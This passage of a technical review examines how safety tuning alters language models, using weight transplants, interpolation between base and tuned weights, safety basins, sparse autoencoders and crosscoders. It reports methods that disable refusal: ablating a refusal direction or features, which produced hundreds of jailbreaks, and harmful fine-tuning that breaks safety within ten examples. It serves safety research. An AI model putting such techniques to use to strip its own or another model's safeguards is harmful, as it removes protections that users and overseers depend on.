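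Moving the tuned weights into the base model also transferred mistaken refusals. With all the tuned MLP weights, the first pair's hybrid refused 33 of the 100 harmless prompts. Zong and colleagues had filtered these prompts too, apparently keeping ones that the tuned model wrongly refused, so 33% is not the rate a user would see. If so, it is the share of the tuned model's errors that moved with the MLP weights. The second half of the layers transferred 44 correct refusals and only 7 errors, so correct refusals and errors do not have to move together.

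The choice of models also limits what the transplants can show about tuning a base model. DeepSeek had already trained the untuned model in the first pair to reason step by step, so it is not a base model in this report's sense. Zong and colleagues describe the tuned model in the second pair as a further fine-tune of Meta's instruction-tuned Llama. Its differences from Llama-3.1-8B therefore include the effects of Meta's instruction tuning as well as those of the later safety training.

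### Concentration and redundancy

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) removed a single refusal direction from the activations of four models, at every layer and token, and the models' harmful replies rose sharply. They accept that refusal involves several features but call this redundancy "not functional", since removing one direction is enough to disable refusal. They were able to train models to have working redundancy by repeatedly removing the directions found so far and teaching the models to refuse without them.

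Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found backups that work, at least in part. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that split activations into many rarely active features, to find features whose removal stops refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 77 of the 110 features they identified were inactive on the harmful prompts. Removing all 110 produced about 600 successful jailbreaks out of 861, while removing only the 33 active features produced 372. Some of the inactive features probably switch on when others are removed.

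These findings are compatible if many layers contribute to the same refusal direction. Replacing a few layers would then leave enough signal from the others, while removing the direction everywhere would block every layer's contribution. If the model refuses only when this shared signal passes a threshold, that would also explain why small transplants do so little. Four tuned layers may add too little signal to trigger a refusal, even though the fully tuned model could lose four layers without noticeable harm.

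Sharma and Trivedi's experiments overlap with the transplants. Moving the first half of the tuned layers into the untuned model is essentially a reverse stitch at mid-depth, and moving the second half is a forward stitch, apart from the output matrix. But the second half of RealSafe-R1-7B produced refusals on 44 of 100 prompts, while Qwen2.5-7B refused 94% when its first 13 layers came from the base model. Prompt filtering explains only part of this gap. Base Qwen2.5-7B refuses about 40% of the unfiltered prompts, so the hybrid must have refused roughly 90% or more of the prompts that the base model answers.

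One possible reason is that Qwen2.5-7B's tuning produced a refusal signal well above the threshold, while RealSafe-R1-7B's signal was closer to it. In the 28-layer example, either half of the network alone is enough to reach a threshold of 10, but neither is enough to reach 20. Neither study tests this explanation directly. Putting untuned MLP weights into layers 9 to 12 of RealSafe-R1-7B would at least show whether the tuned model also depends on the group of layers that best installs refusal.

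## Blending the weights of the two models

Instead of transplanting selected weights, researchers can blend the two models. This linear interpolation moves every weight the same fraction λ of the way from its base value to its tuned one, which gives a new model with weights θ(λ). A weight of 0.30 in the base model and 0.34 in the tuned model, for example, becomes 0.31 at λ = 0.25. Researchers build blends at 20 or 30 evenly spaced values of λ and test each one as a model in its own right. (When Sharma and Trivedi blended activations, they left both sets of weights as they were.)

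A blend of two working networks can fail, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey, trace much of the difficulty to the arbitrary order of a network's hidden units. Consider a tiny network with two hidden units:

f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = x

Suppose a network has two hidden units, with input weights of 1 and −1 and output weights of 1 and −1. Swapping the units changes both pairs to −1 and 1 but leaves the function unchanged. Averaging the weights of the original and swapped networks makes every weight 0, so the blend outputs 0 for every input. A base model and its tuned copy mostly avoid this problem because fine-tuning starts with the units in the same order.

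### Loss barriers

The loss barrier is the rise in loss along the path. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, subtracted the mean of the two endpoints from the highest point on the path:

barrier = max L(θ(λ)) − ½ [L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)]

They measured the barrier in classification error and counted two networks as linearly mode connected if it was below 2 percentage points. Song and Zheng subtract the worse endpoint instead of the mean when calculating the barrier. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) defines the barrier as the largest rise above a straight line between the two endpoint losses.

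The versions agree when both endpoints have the same loss but can differ a lot when one has a higher loss than the other. The table shows three invented paths from a model with a loss of 2.00 to one with a loss of 2.40.

| Loss at λ = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | Peak minus mean | Peak minus worse endpoint | Largest rise above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00, 2.02, 2.08, 2.20, 2.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
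| 2.00, 2.30, 2.38, 2.40, 2.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2.00, 2.40, 2.70, 2.60, 2.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

On the bottom path, the peak is 2.70 and the mean of the endpoints is 2.20, so the barrier by Frankle and colleagues' formula is 0.50. The top path has no bump, but the same formula gives it a barrier of 0.20, which is half the gap between its endpoints. On the middle path, most of the damage comes in the first quarter, but subtracting the worse endpoint from the peak hides this.

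*BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) gives the mean-based formula only for two models with about the same loss, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) defines connectivity partly by comparable losses. A base model and its tuned copy may well not have comparable losses, since tuning optimises for something other than predicting web text. If they don't, the whole loss curve between them is more useful than any single barrier value.

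### Why a shared start usually gives a connected path

Frankle and colleagues tested how much shared training two networks need. They trained image classifiers for a while, made two copies of each, and finished training the copies on the same data in different random orders. When the copies split at the very start of training, blending their weights raised the error to the level of random guessing in all but the smallest network. Blending no longer raised the error when the split came after about 3% of training for one small network (ResNet-20) and about 20% for a larger one (ResNet-50). The result held for the two mid-sized networks they checked when the copies got a full-length training run after the split, so later splits did not help merely by giving the copies less time to drift apart.

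Safety tuning starts once pretraining has finished, well after any of these points. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) likewise describes shared early training as one of two usual routes to a flat straight path. The other is to reorder one network's units until they match those of the other network.

Distance matters too. For the midpoint of two models, Song and Zheng give a standard bound, where M is the greatest curvature of the loss:

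L(midpoint) − ½ [L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)] ≤ (M/8) × ‖θ_A − θ_B‖²

Halving the distance between the models cuts the bound to a quarter. For a given distance, the bound would be the same whether the training had taught the model to refuse requests or to write sonnets. It may be very loose in practice, because M depends on the sharpest direction anywhere in the region, and language models have some extremely sharp directions.

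Measurements on fine-tuned language models are consistent with this. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) reports that the barrier between pairs of models fine-tuned with LoRA grew with training time but stayed below 0.35 even when the models were heavily overfitted. If the loss is in the usual natural-log units, a rise of 0.35 means the blend gives the correct token about 30% less probability on average, which is noticeable but far from a breakdown. One exception is *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, which found separate low-loss regions. The study also searched for a reordering of units that would join the regions and found none, so mismatched units are unlikely to explain the separation.

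We should therefore expect a flat path between a base model and its safety-tuned copy by default. Such a path is weak evidence that the tuning was shallow, because much deeper changes could also leave it flat. A clear barrier would be more surprising and so more informative.

### Language loss and refusal along the path

In "mode connectivity", a mode is a minimum of the loss, and the original question was whether a path of low loss connects two minima of the same loss. A base model and a safety-tuned model are trained on different losses. Pretraining minimised the error in predicting text, while safety tuning minimised something like the error in predicting refusals, or maximised a reward.

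Researchers can measure two curves between the base model and the tuned one, language loss and the refusal rate on harmful prompts. For language loss, they can use perplexity on ordinary text, as *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) does with Wikipedia articles for models trained independently. The refusal rate has to rise somewhere between the two models because they differ by design, so the idea of a "barrier" doesn't apply to it. The important measurements are where refusal rises and whether the model still writes sensibly there.

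A refusal rate can also stay flat while the model underneath keeps changing. Suppose the tuned model's reply to a harmful request opens with "I" and the base model's with "To", and that the gap between the two tokens' scores happens to change evenly along the path:

| λ | Score of "I" minus score of "To" | Probability of "I" (of the two) | Most likely opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 12% | "To" |
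| 0.25 | 0 | 50% | tie |
| 0.5 | 2 | 88% | "I" |
| 0.75 | 4 | 98% | "I" |
| 1 | 6 | 99.8% | "I" |

If the model always picks the most likely token, it refuses for three-quarters of the path, even though each step towards the base model weakens the refusal by the same amount. Real networks will not change this evenly, and refusal may not even rise steadily with λ, since Zong and colleagues found that adding tuned blocks sometimes lowered refusals.

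Refusal on harmful prompts is also incomplete as a score, since a blend that refused everything would look perfectly safe. *SLIM* (2026), which searches for good mixtures of several fine-tuned models, deals with this by combining the refusal rate on harmful prompts, R_h, with the rate on benign ones, R_b:

balanced safety = (R_h + 100 − R_b) / 2

A model that refuses everything scores 50, as does one that refuses nothing.

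### Peng and colleagues' safety basin

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) did the founding work on how changing a model's weights affects its safety. They blended base Llama-2-7B with its chat version in different proportions and gave each blend the first 80 harmful requests in AdvBench. They measured the attack success rate as the share of replies that contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. They tested every blend twice, once with Llama-2's chat template and once with plain text, to check that the difference came from the weights and not the format.

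Either way, the chat model was far safer than the base model. With the chat template, blends near the chat model were as safe as the chat model. This surprised Peng and colleagues, who had half expected any change to the chat model's weights to be dangerous, because others had shown that a little harmful fine-tuning destroys safety. The flat stretch in safety near the chat model fits the threshold example above. It also resembles Sharma and Trivedi's finding with the activations of the same pair, where refusals held up until the base model's share passed one half.

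The curve is less reliable at the base model's end. Peng and colleagues note that the base model's attack success rate with the chat template was below 100% partly because the model tended to repeat the system prompt, which the keyword detector counted as a refusal. Llama-2's system prompt includes a long passage about harmful and unethical content. The curve therefore understates how much safety changes along the path, and the error could also shift the point where safety appears to break down. They scored the path only for refusal, so the curve doesn't show how well the blends predict ordinary text.

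They then moved the chat model's weights in random directions. For each layer i, they scaled the random direction d to the size of the layer's own weights:

θ_i(α) = θ_i + α × ‖θ_i‖ × d_i / ‖d_i‖

At α = 0.1, the change to each layer is a tenth as long as the layer's weights, treated as a vector. In all four chat models tested, safety stayed at its original level for small α and then dropped almost all at once as α increased. Peng and colleagues called the safe region the "safety basin". The pattern does not depend on the keyword list, since it also appeared when they replaced the keyword detector with Llama Guard 2, a model trained to classify unsafe text. It appeared with a different set of harmful prompts as well. Llama-2-13B-Chat had a wider basin than the 7B version.

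Some of the collapse occurs because the model breaks down. At α = 0.5 and −0.5, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced gibberish, which contains no refusal phrases and so counts as a successful attack under the keyword rule. The safety failure was real at α = −0.25, where the model began a tutorial on making computer viruses but still solved a simple sum about a start-up's spending. At α = 0.25 in the same direction, it refused the virus request but muddled the sum. Perplexity stayed low until |α| passed about 0.4, so there is a range of α in which the model is fluent but unsafe.

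Sampling random directions shows very little about the direction towards the base model, however. Under Peng and colleagues' formula, two random directions in n dimensions have an average overlap of √(2/(πn)), which is about 0.00001 for 7 billion weights, so no practical number of random samples would come close to the direction towards the base model.

### The VISAGE score

Peng and colleagues summarise the basin with a score called VISAGE, which averages 100 minus the attack success rate over random values of α between −0.5 and 0.5. They average over three random directions, after finding that eight gave nearly the same result. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) used 100 directions and tracked how far VISAGE fell during further training.

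The definition leaves out any point where the attack success rate is 100. Under a literal reading, a model that is perfectly safe up to |α| = 0.1 and fully unsafe beyond that scores 100, and so does one that stays safe up to 0.3. VISAGE would then measure the basin's depth but hardly reflect its width. Peng and colleagues describe it as an average depth and suggest measuring width separately in future work, but *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* treats the score as the basin's volume.

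They propose VISAGE as a way to predict how easily fine-tuning will break a model. The direct evidence is a comparison of two models:

| Model | VISAGE | Attack success after 10 harmful examples | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 85.3 | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 73.3 | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% |

These rates are for all 520 AdvBench prompts. Llama-2 holds up slightly better, but both models are thoroughly broken after ten examples, and two models are too few to establish a correlation. The same paper also reports a score of 77.4 for Vicuna, under what appears to be the same default prompt, so differences of a few points may be noise. VISAGE also depends heavily on the system prompt: removing it cut the score of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 from 74.1 to 20.8 with the weights unchanged.

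### Basins for other abilities, and cliffs

Peng and colleagues thought the basin shape was unique to safety, because scores on three subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, changed more gradually and did not always peak at the original weights. But Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, perturbed three models of 7 to 8 billion weights and found basins for general knowledge, mathematics and coding as well as safety. The basins grew with model size, and a model with half a billion weights had a smooth slope instead. The safety basin was as wide as the one for general knowledge in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but much narrower in the Mistral model.

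Chen and colleagues tested more models and abilities, so their account is more convincing. If they are right, a flat region around a chat model is a general property of large models, and we can't learn anything specific about safety training from it.

The flatness also depends on the scoring method. Chen and colleagues marked each answer as right or wrong. When they used the probability of the right answer instead, smooth curves replaced the basins, as the threshold example would predict. They argue that thresholds do not fully explain the basins, because inside a basin the model often words its answer quite differently and still gets it right. That shows some stability in meaning, but a model could reword its answer and still be moving towards the edge of the basin.

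The models were robust to changes in their weights in most random directions. Chen and colleagues found with 99% confidence that Qwen2.5-7B was robust on AdvBench in over 90% of directions, for noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on each weight. But in the worst direction their search turned up, every ability collapsed after a tiny step. In the direction of fine-tuning on harmful examples, safety collapsed quickly but mathematics, coding and general knowledge survived.

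In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that a tuned model's weights can move a long way along the line between the base and tuned models without making the model unsafe, but only a short way in directions set by harmful fine-tuning. They call this a "narrow safety basin". The safe stretch of the line must end somewhere before the base model, which lacks the safeguards. They also stress that the harmful directions are almost at right angles to this line, though nearly any two directions in such a large space are.

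Their practical result is stronger. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 examples, up to 20% of them harmful, and penalised the part of each update that pointed away from the base-to-tuned direction. On average, 4.1% of the model's replies were harmful, compared with 21.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, and accuracy on the intended task was no worse. Some of this benefit may come from limiting changes to the weights at all, rather than from the particular direction chosen.

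### Blends of models with different post-training

Developers blend checkpoints for practical reasons, and their results show how well blended models perform on abilities other than refusal. The most relevant study, *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), blends base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma-3. As λ rises, the model follows instructions better but becomes overconfident, so its stated probabilities match its accuracy less well. The blends handled this trade-off better than a straight line between the two original models' results would predict. A model halfway between base and tuned is evidently usable, at least in this family.

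*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) reports something similar for OpenLLaMA-3B before and after RLHF. Simply averaging the weights kept more of the pretrained abilities for a given amount of alignment than the other methods tried, and the trade-off varied greatly depending on which layers were averaged. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024) extends the line between the two models past the more aligned one, which amounts to setting λ above 1. It finds that this can improve released models without more training, suggesting that the original training stopped short of the best point in that direction.

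*System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2026) blended two versions of Qwen3-4B, one that answers directly and one trained to think at length before answering. The figures below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Share of the thinking model | Accuracy | Replies in the thinking style |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 81.0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 85.3% | 64% |
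| 0.7 | 89.9% | 100% |
| 1 | 88.2% | 100% |

As the blend shifts from one model to the other, accuracy rises fairly smoothly and peaks before the end, while visible thinking appears over a short range in the middle. Refusal may well behave the same way, appearing at a threshold while the underlying change is gradual.

The paper infers that the two models are linearly mode connected because their weights have a cosine similarity above 0.99, but it doesn't measure the loss barrier between them. Two weight vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.99 differ by about 14% of their length, and Chen and colleagues found worst-case directions in which a much smaller step can ruin a model. The benchmark scores are better evidence that the two models are connected.

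### Whether a connected path means shared mechanisms

These paths can also be read more ambitiously, as showing whether two models work in the same way. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) call two models mechanistically similar if they are unaffected by the same changes to the input. For example, a classifier that recognises a bird by its shape is not mechanistically similar to one that relies on the sky behind the bird, because changing the background affects only the second.

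Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if no straight low-loss path joins two minima, even after reordering units, then the models use different mechanisms. The conjecture has to allow for reordering because the two tiny networks at the start of this section compute exactly the same function and still have a barrier between them. They prove the claim in a simplified one-hidden-layer setting and support it with experiments on larger networks.

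In the main experiment, each training image contained a small box whose position indicated the correct class. Classifiers were trained on these images, then fine-tuned on images without boxes. With small or medium learning rates, the fine-tuned network usually stayed connected to the original and kept using the box. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared between the two, and the fine-tuned network stopped responding to the box in the old way.

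One set of results shows how little ordinary fine-tuning could change. Researchers trained a network on data in which 60% of the images had a box indicating the answer, then fine-tuned it on 2,500 clean images. It classified clean images with 75.7% accuracy, but when the researchers scrambled the picture and left the box in place, it still gave the answer the box indicated 83.4% of the time. They then trained a network with two extra terms, one to create a barrier between it and the original network and one to make it treat images with and without boxes alike. This network followed the box only 8.8% of the time, about chance with ten classes, and was nearly as accurate on clean images.

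Even if safety tuning is also ordinary fine-tuning, and the tuned model stays connected to the base, it doesn't follow that the base model's mechanisms are all still there. That inference needs the converse of the conjecture, namely that connected models share their mechanisms. Song and Zheng credit Lubana and colleagues with showing this, but Lubana and colleagues did not, and they say in their conclusion that their claims allow for connected models with different mechanisms.

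A simple case shows why. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the training data, and the right answer is their common value. One model outputs x₁ and another outputs x₂. Every blend of the two outputs

(1 − λ) x₁ + λ x₂

which is correct on all the training data, so the path is perfectly flat. Yet the models rely on entirely different inputs, and they disagree as soon as x₁ and x₂ come apart. Lubana and colleagues regard such exceptions as mainly theoretical, and in their image experiments models with different mechanisms generally did lack a straight path. They suggest that the exceptions arise when the two mechanisms are about equally complex. Nobody knows how complex a refusal mechanism is compared with whatever it replaces.

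This is also hard to apply to language models because Lubana and colleagues compare minima of one loss on one dataset. Web text contains few harmful requests addressed to an assistant, so the loss on web text could stay flat along a path between two models even if the handling of those requests changed completely. In the spirit of their definition, a base model that answers harmful and harmless requests alike already differs in mechanism from a tuned model that separates them, regardless of how the loss changes along the path.

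*SafeEvo* (2026) gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. It traces the set of components that support refusal in Llama-3-8B during supervised safety training. The base model's set and the set after several rounds of training had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.60, meaning that 60% of the components in either set were in both. Two sets of 100 components with this overlap would share 75. The checkpoints are very likely connected, since they share a parent and are only a few training steps apart, but the overlap figures do not measure this. The method used to find the components could also account for some of the turnover.

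Peng and colleagues measured refusal in blends of base and chat Llama-2-7B, and *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* measured instruction following and calibration in blends of base and tuned Gemma-3. Neither shows whether the blends that still refuse also still predict text well. Jain and colleagues interpolated between an instruction-tuned model and a safety-tuned one, which keeps general chat training out of the comparison.

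A fuller test would measure perplexity, refusal of harmful prompts and refusal of harmless prompts for one pair of models at every λ, using the same template throughout. It would then repeat the measurements with a copy of the base model tuned to the same extent on a harmless task. If only the safety-tuned copy had a barrier in language loss, that would be good evidence that safety training had disrupted the base model's computation. If neither copy had one, the refusal curve would still show how far the weights could move back towards the base model before refusals stopped. But blending changes every layer at once, so finding the features that produce those refusals requires examining the activations.

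## Whether the two models share features and a refusal direction

A similarity score such as CKA gives one number for a whole layer, so it can't show which parts of the activations changed. A sparse autoencoder splits each activation into a short list of features. Researchers can then check whether the base and tuned models use the same features and whether they use them in the same situations.

### Testing one model's autoencoder on the other

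An autoencoder has an encoder, which decides which features are active, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from them. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, used this version:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the original activation and x̂ is the reconstruction. W_enc scores every feature in the dictionary, TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. Training adjusts the weights to minimise ‖x − x̂‖². Because only a few features are active for each reconstruction, individual features tend to specialise, for example in Python code. Galichin and colleagues allowed 100 active features out of 65,536.

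To test whether features transfer, researchers freeze an autoencoder trained on the base model and feed it the tuned model's activations. They usually report the fraction of variance left unexplained, which is 0 when the reconstruction is perfect and 1 when it is no better than always guessing the average activation.

In early tests in 2024, autoencoders trained on the base models worked surprisingly well in the tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5-0.5B. They failed on the fewer than 1% of tokens with unusually large activations, such as the marker that starts a text. They also failed throughout the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed more than usual during tuning.

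Galichin and colleagues repeated the test on six pairs of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, at three depths in each. Their autoencoders were trained on web text. Running the base model on conversations instead raised unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the tuned model on the same conversations added only 2 to 3%, so most of the increase came from the text rather than the tuning. For the Qwen2.5 pairs, both increases were very small, which the researchers attribute to conversations in Qwen's pretraining data.

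Transfer may be harder near the output. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Autoencoders trained on the base model worked well in the instruction-tuned version at five of the six layers tested, but noticeably worse at the deepest.

### What a good reconstruction can hide

Suppose a base autoencoder has one feature for weapons, with direction w, and another for apologies, with direction a. On a request for bomb-making instructions, the base model's activation is 3w and the tuned model's is 3w + 2a. The autoencoder reconstructs both perfectly, even though only the tuned model activates the apology feature. Reconstruction error therefore shows whether the dictionary contains suitable directions, but not when a model uses them.

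Like CKA, unexplained variance can miss a decisive direction that accounts for little of the variance. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) shows that the measure can stay low even after a large change in the weights. When the pruning method Wanda removed half the weights of Gemma 3 1B, an autoencoder trained on the intact model left 2.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 1.1% before pruning. Wanda tries to remove weights that matter little, however, so this is not a typical way to change a model.

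Another common measure, "loss recovered", can also make transfer look better than it is. Researchers replace a layer's activations with the reconstructions and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting text:

loss recovered = (L_zeroed − L_reconstructed) / (L_zeroed − L_original)

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) measured how well autoencoders reconstruct the activations of the tuned version of Gemma-2-2B on replies to ordinary instructions. At layer 15, the base autoencoder recovered 98% of the loss, and after further training on conversations it recovered 100%. But the loss itself rose from 0.299 to 0.445 with the base autoencoder and only to 0.321 with the retrained one, so the base autoencoder increased the loss almost seven times as much. The percentages are close because they are calculated relative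 to L_zeroed, the loss with the layer's activations set to zero, which is so high that nearly any reconstruction scores well.

### Feature drift

Galichin and colleagues argue that tuning mostly changes when existing features activate, which they call feature drift. They gave both models the same web text and selected the tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13 to 17% of tokens depending on depth. On these tokens, 10 to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both. If each model had 100 active features, they would share 18 to 67 of them.

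They also checked that the autoencoder's reconstruction was closer to the tuned activation than the base activation was. The squared error of the reconstruction was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations. This is less informative than it sounds, because the selected tokens were those where the models differ a lot. Two activations of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9 have a squared distance of 2 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2, so an autoencoder with a squared error of 0.1 would have a ratio of 0.5 or less on every selected token. The low feature overlap also needs a baseline, such as the overlap after adding random noise of the same size, because a small disturbance can change which features rank in the top 100.

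The case study of refusal in Gemma-2-2B is more direct. Galichin and colleagues computed the tuned model's refusal direction at layer 15 as Nakamura did, from average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. For each model, they then ranked the base autoencoder's features by how much more strongly the features activated on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. Only 5 of the top 64 features were the same for both models.

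They used each set of 64 features to approximate the refusal direction and tested both approximations in the tuned model. Removing the one built from the tuned model's top features cut the share of safe replies to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%, as removing the true direction did. Removing the one built from the base model's top features left about 70% of replies safe. Adding the first approximation made the tuned model refuse about half of a set of harmless prompts, while adding the second made it refuse under 5%. A base autoencoder therefore contains features that can control refusal in the tuned model, but they are mostly not the ones that respond most to harmful prompts in the base model.

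The small overlap probably overstates the drift, though, because Galichin and colleagues used a chat template for the tuned model and plain text for the base model, and read the two models' activations at different tokens. Nakamura's comparisons showed how much such a mismatch can distort the apparent effect of tuning.

Nor does the case study show that tuning added no new directions. The approximation from the tuned model's features had a cosine of only 0.51 with the true refusal direction. The share of the direction's squared length that it missed is

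1 − 0.51² ≈ 0.74

The missing 74% could lie along other base features, or along directions that the base autoencoder doesn't have.

Yeo and colleagues also found base features that control refusal in the tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Reversing the sign of 20 features per prompt could make the models comply with harmful requests. Some of these features responded to particular kinds of harm, while others seemed to promote refusal regardless of the kind of harm. Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by about half in both models, while suppressing random features reduced it by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. If the base model has both kinds of feature but a weaker link between them, tuning could produce refusals mainly by strengthening that link, but Yeo and colleagues did not run the same test on the base models.

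### How well a base autoencoder captures the refusal direction

In Yeo and colleagues' tests on Gemma-2-2B, the base autoencoder reconstructed the tuned model's refusal direction with a cosine of 0.86. This is higher than Galichin and colleagues' 0.51, probably because the reconstruction was not limited to 64 features. Training the autoencoder further on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chatbot conversations, raised the cosine to 0.98 and reduced the unreconstructed share of the direction's squared length from 26% to 4%.

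This gap isn't necessarily the part of refusal that tuning added, because Yeo and colleagues' "chat" autoencoder was trained on new text as well as, apparently, a new model. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024) separates the two effects by training four autoencoders on Qwen1.5-0.5B, one for each combination of base or tuned model and web text or conversations. All four used the same chat formatting. The choice of text mattered more than the choice of model, since an autoencoder trained on the base model with conversations reconstructed the tuned model's refusal direction better than one trained on the tuned model with web text.

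In the tuned model, a single feature from the autoencoder trained on conversations approximated the refusal direction about as well as 32 features from the one trained on web text. The likely reason is that requests for harmful help are rare on the web, so a web-text autoencoder gains little by giving them a separate feature. Its closest match to the refusal direction was a general feature that activated on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". The conversation autoencoder had a more specific feature, which activated at the end of harmful requests, just before the reply.

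This experiment used one small model and one autoencoder per combination, so it can't settle what caused the gap in Gemma. But it gives a good reason not to treat the difference between 0.86 and 0.98 as a measure of new mechanisms. It also suggests that the base version of Qwen already had something close to the refusal direction, at least when its input was in a chat format.

### One dictionary for both models

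An autoencoder trained on the base model can describe the tuned model only in terms of the base model's features. A crosscoder, a method from Anthropic, learns a single dictionary from both. For each token, it reads the two models' activations at the same layer and calculates one strength, f_j, for each feature j. It then rebuilds each activation using that model's own set of directions:

x̂_base = Σⱼ f_j d_j,base + b_base
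x̂_tuned = Σⱼ f_j d_j,tuned + b_tuned

If a feature has a long direction in both models, both use it. If its direction in the base model has shrunk to zero, the feature appears to exist only in the tuned model. In Gemma-2-2B, crosscoders found thousands of these "chat-only" features, which seemed to be concepts that tuning had introduced.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many of them were artefacts. The original crosscoder keeps its features sparse by adding a penalty to the loss, in proportion to

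f_j × (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,tuned‖)

This penalty can erase the weaker version of a feature. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the tuned model and 0.1 in the base model. With f_j held at 1 and a penalty weight of 0.2, training minimises (0.1 − b)² + 0.2b, where b is the length of the base direction. The minimum is at b = 0, so a concept that both models have looks exclusive to the tuned model. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

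The penalty can also split a shared concept into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature. If the concept has a strength of 1 in both models, the penalty is 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 for one shared feature and 1 × (1 + 0) + 1 × (0 + 1) = 2 for the two separate features, so it doesn't favor the shared version. Minder and colleagues found pairs of this kind with identical directions, and they call this "latent decoupling".

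To detect both problems, they developed a test called latent scaling. It takes a feature's direction in the tuned model and finds the multiple, β, that best explains each model's data. The ratio β_base/β_tuned should be near 0 for a feature that only the tuned model has and near 1 for one that both share. They calculated this ratio separately for the crosscoder's reconstructions, where split features show up, and for its errors, where erased features show up. Most of the original crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features failed the test.

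Minder and colleagues then replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features across a batch of inputs. A shared concept takes up one of the limited places instead of two, and nothing pushes a weak direction to zero. The new crosscoder labelled fewer features as chat-only, but most of those passed the test. Later crosscoder studies, including *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), also use BatchTopK.

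### What remained specific to the tuned model

Several of the surviving features concern refusal. One activated strongly on "How to build a bomb?" but not at all on a hostile remark about French people, while another did the reverse. Others responded to false statements by the user or to questions about the model's own feelings. So refusal in the tuned model seems to involve several features with different triggers, even if one direction can switch it off.

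Minder and colleagues found that 40% of chat-only features activated mainly on the chat template's special markers, which base models may rarely have seen. These features could be specific to the tuned model because tuning taught it to gather information about the request at those markers.

They also tested whether the features affect behaviour, using a modified forward stitch. They took the base model's activations at layer 13, added the tuned model's version of selected features, and ran the result through the tuned model's remaining layers. They ranked 3,176 features from the BatchTopK crosscoder by how specific they were to the tuned model. Adding the top half reduced the KL divergence from the tuned model's predictions by 50% near the start of the reply, and adding the bottom half reduced it by 6%. Restoring the tuned model's activations only at the template markers reduced the divergence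 at least as much as adding the top half. The test used general conversations, so it is better evidence about chat behaviour than about safety.

The crosscoder also missed much of the difference between the models. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (2025), Dumas, Minder and Nanda report that adding what it had captured closed about 60% of the gap in predictions, and adding only what it had missed also closed about 60%. The two can add up to more than 100% because the later layers are not linear. An ordinary autoencoder trained directly on the difference, x_tuned − x_base, closed 88%.

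Even a genuine chat-only feature may represent a concept the base model already has. On each token, a crosscoder gives a feature a single strength for both models, so it cannot represent a feature that both models have but use on different tokens. Suppose the base model activates an apology direction when a character in a story says sorry, and the tuned model also activates it after harmful requests. The crosscoder needs an extra feature for those requests, with a zero direction in the base model. This extra feature would look chat-only even though its direction in the tuned model is the old apology direction. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell new features from old ones with new triggers, so their results are compatible with feature drift.

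### Truthfulness transfers better than refusal

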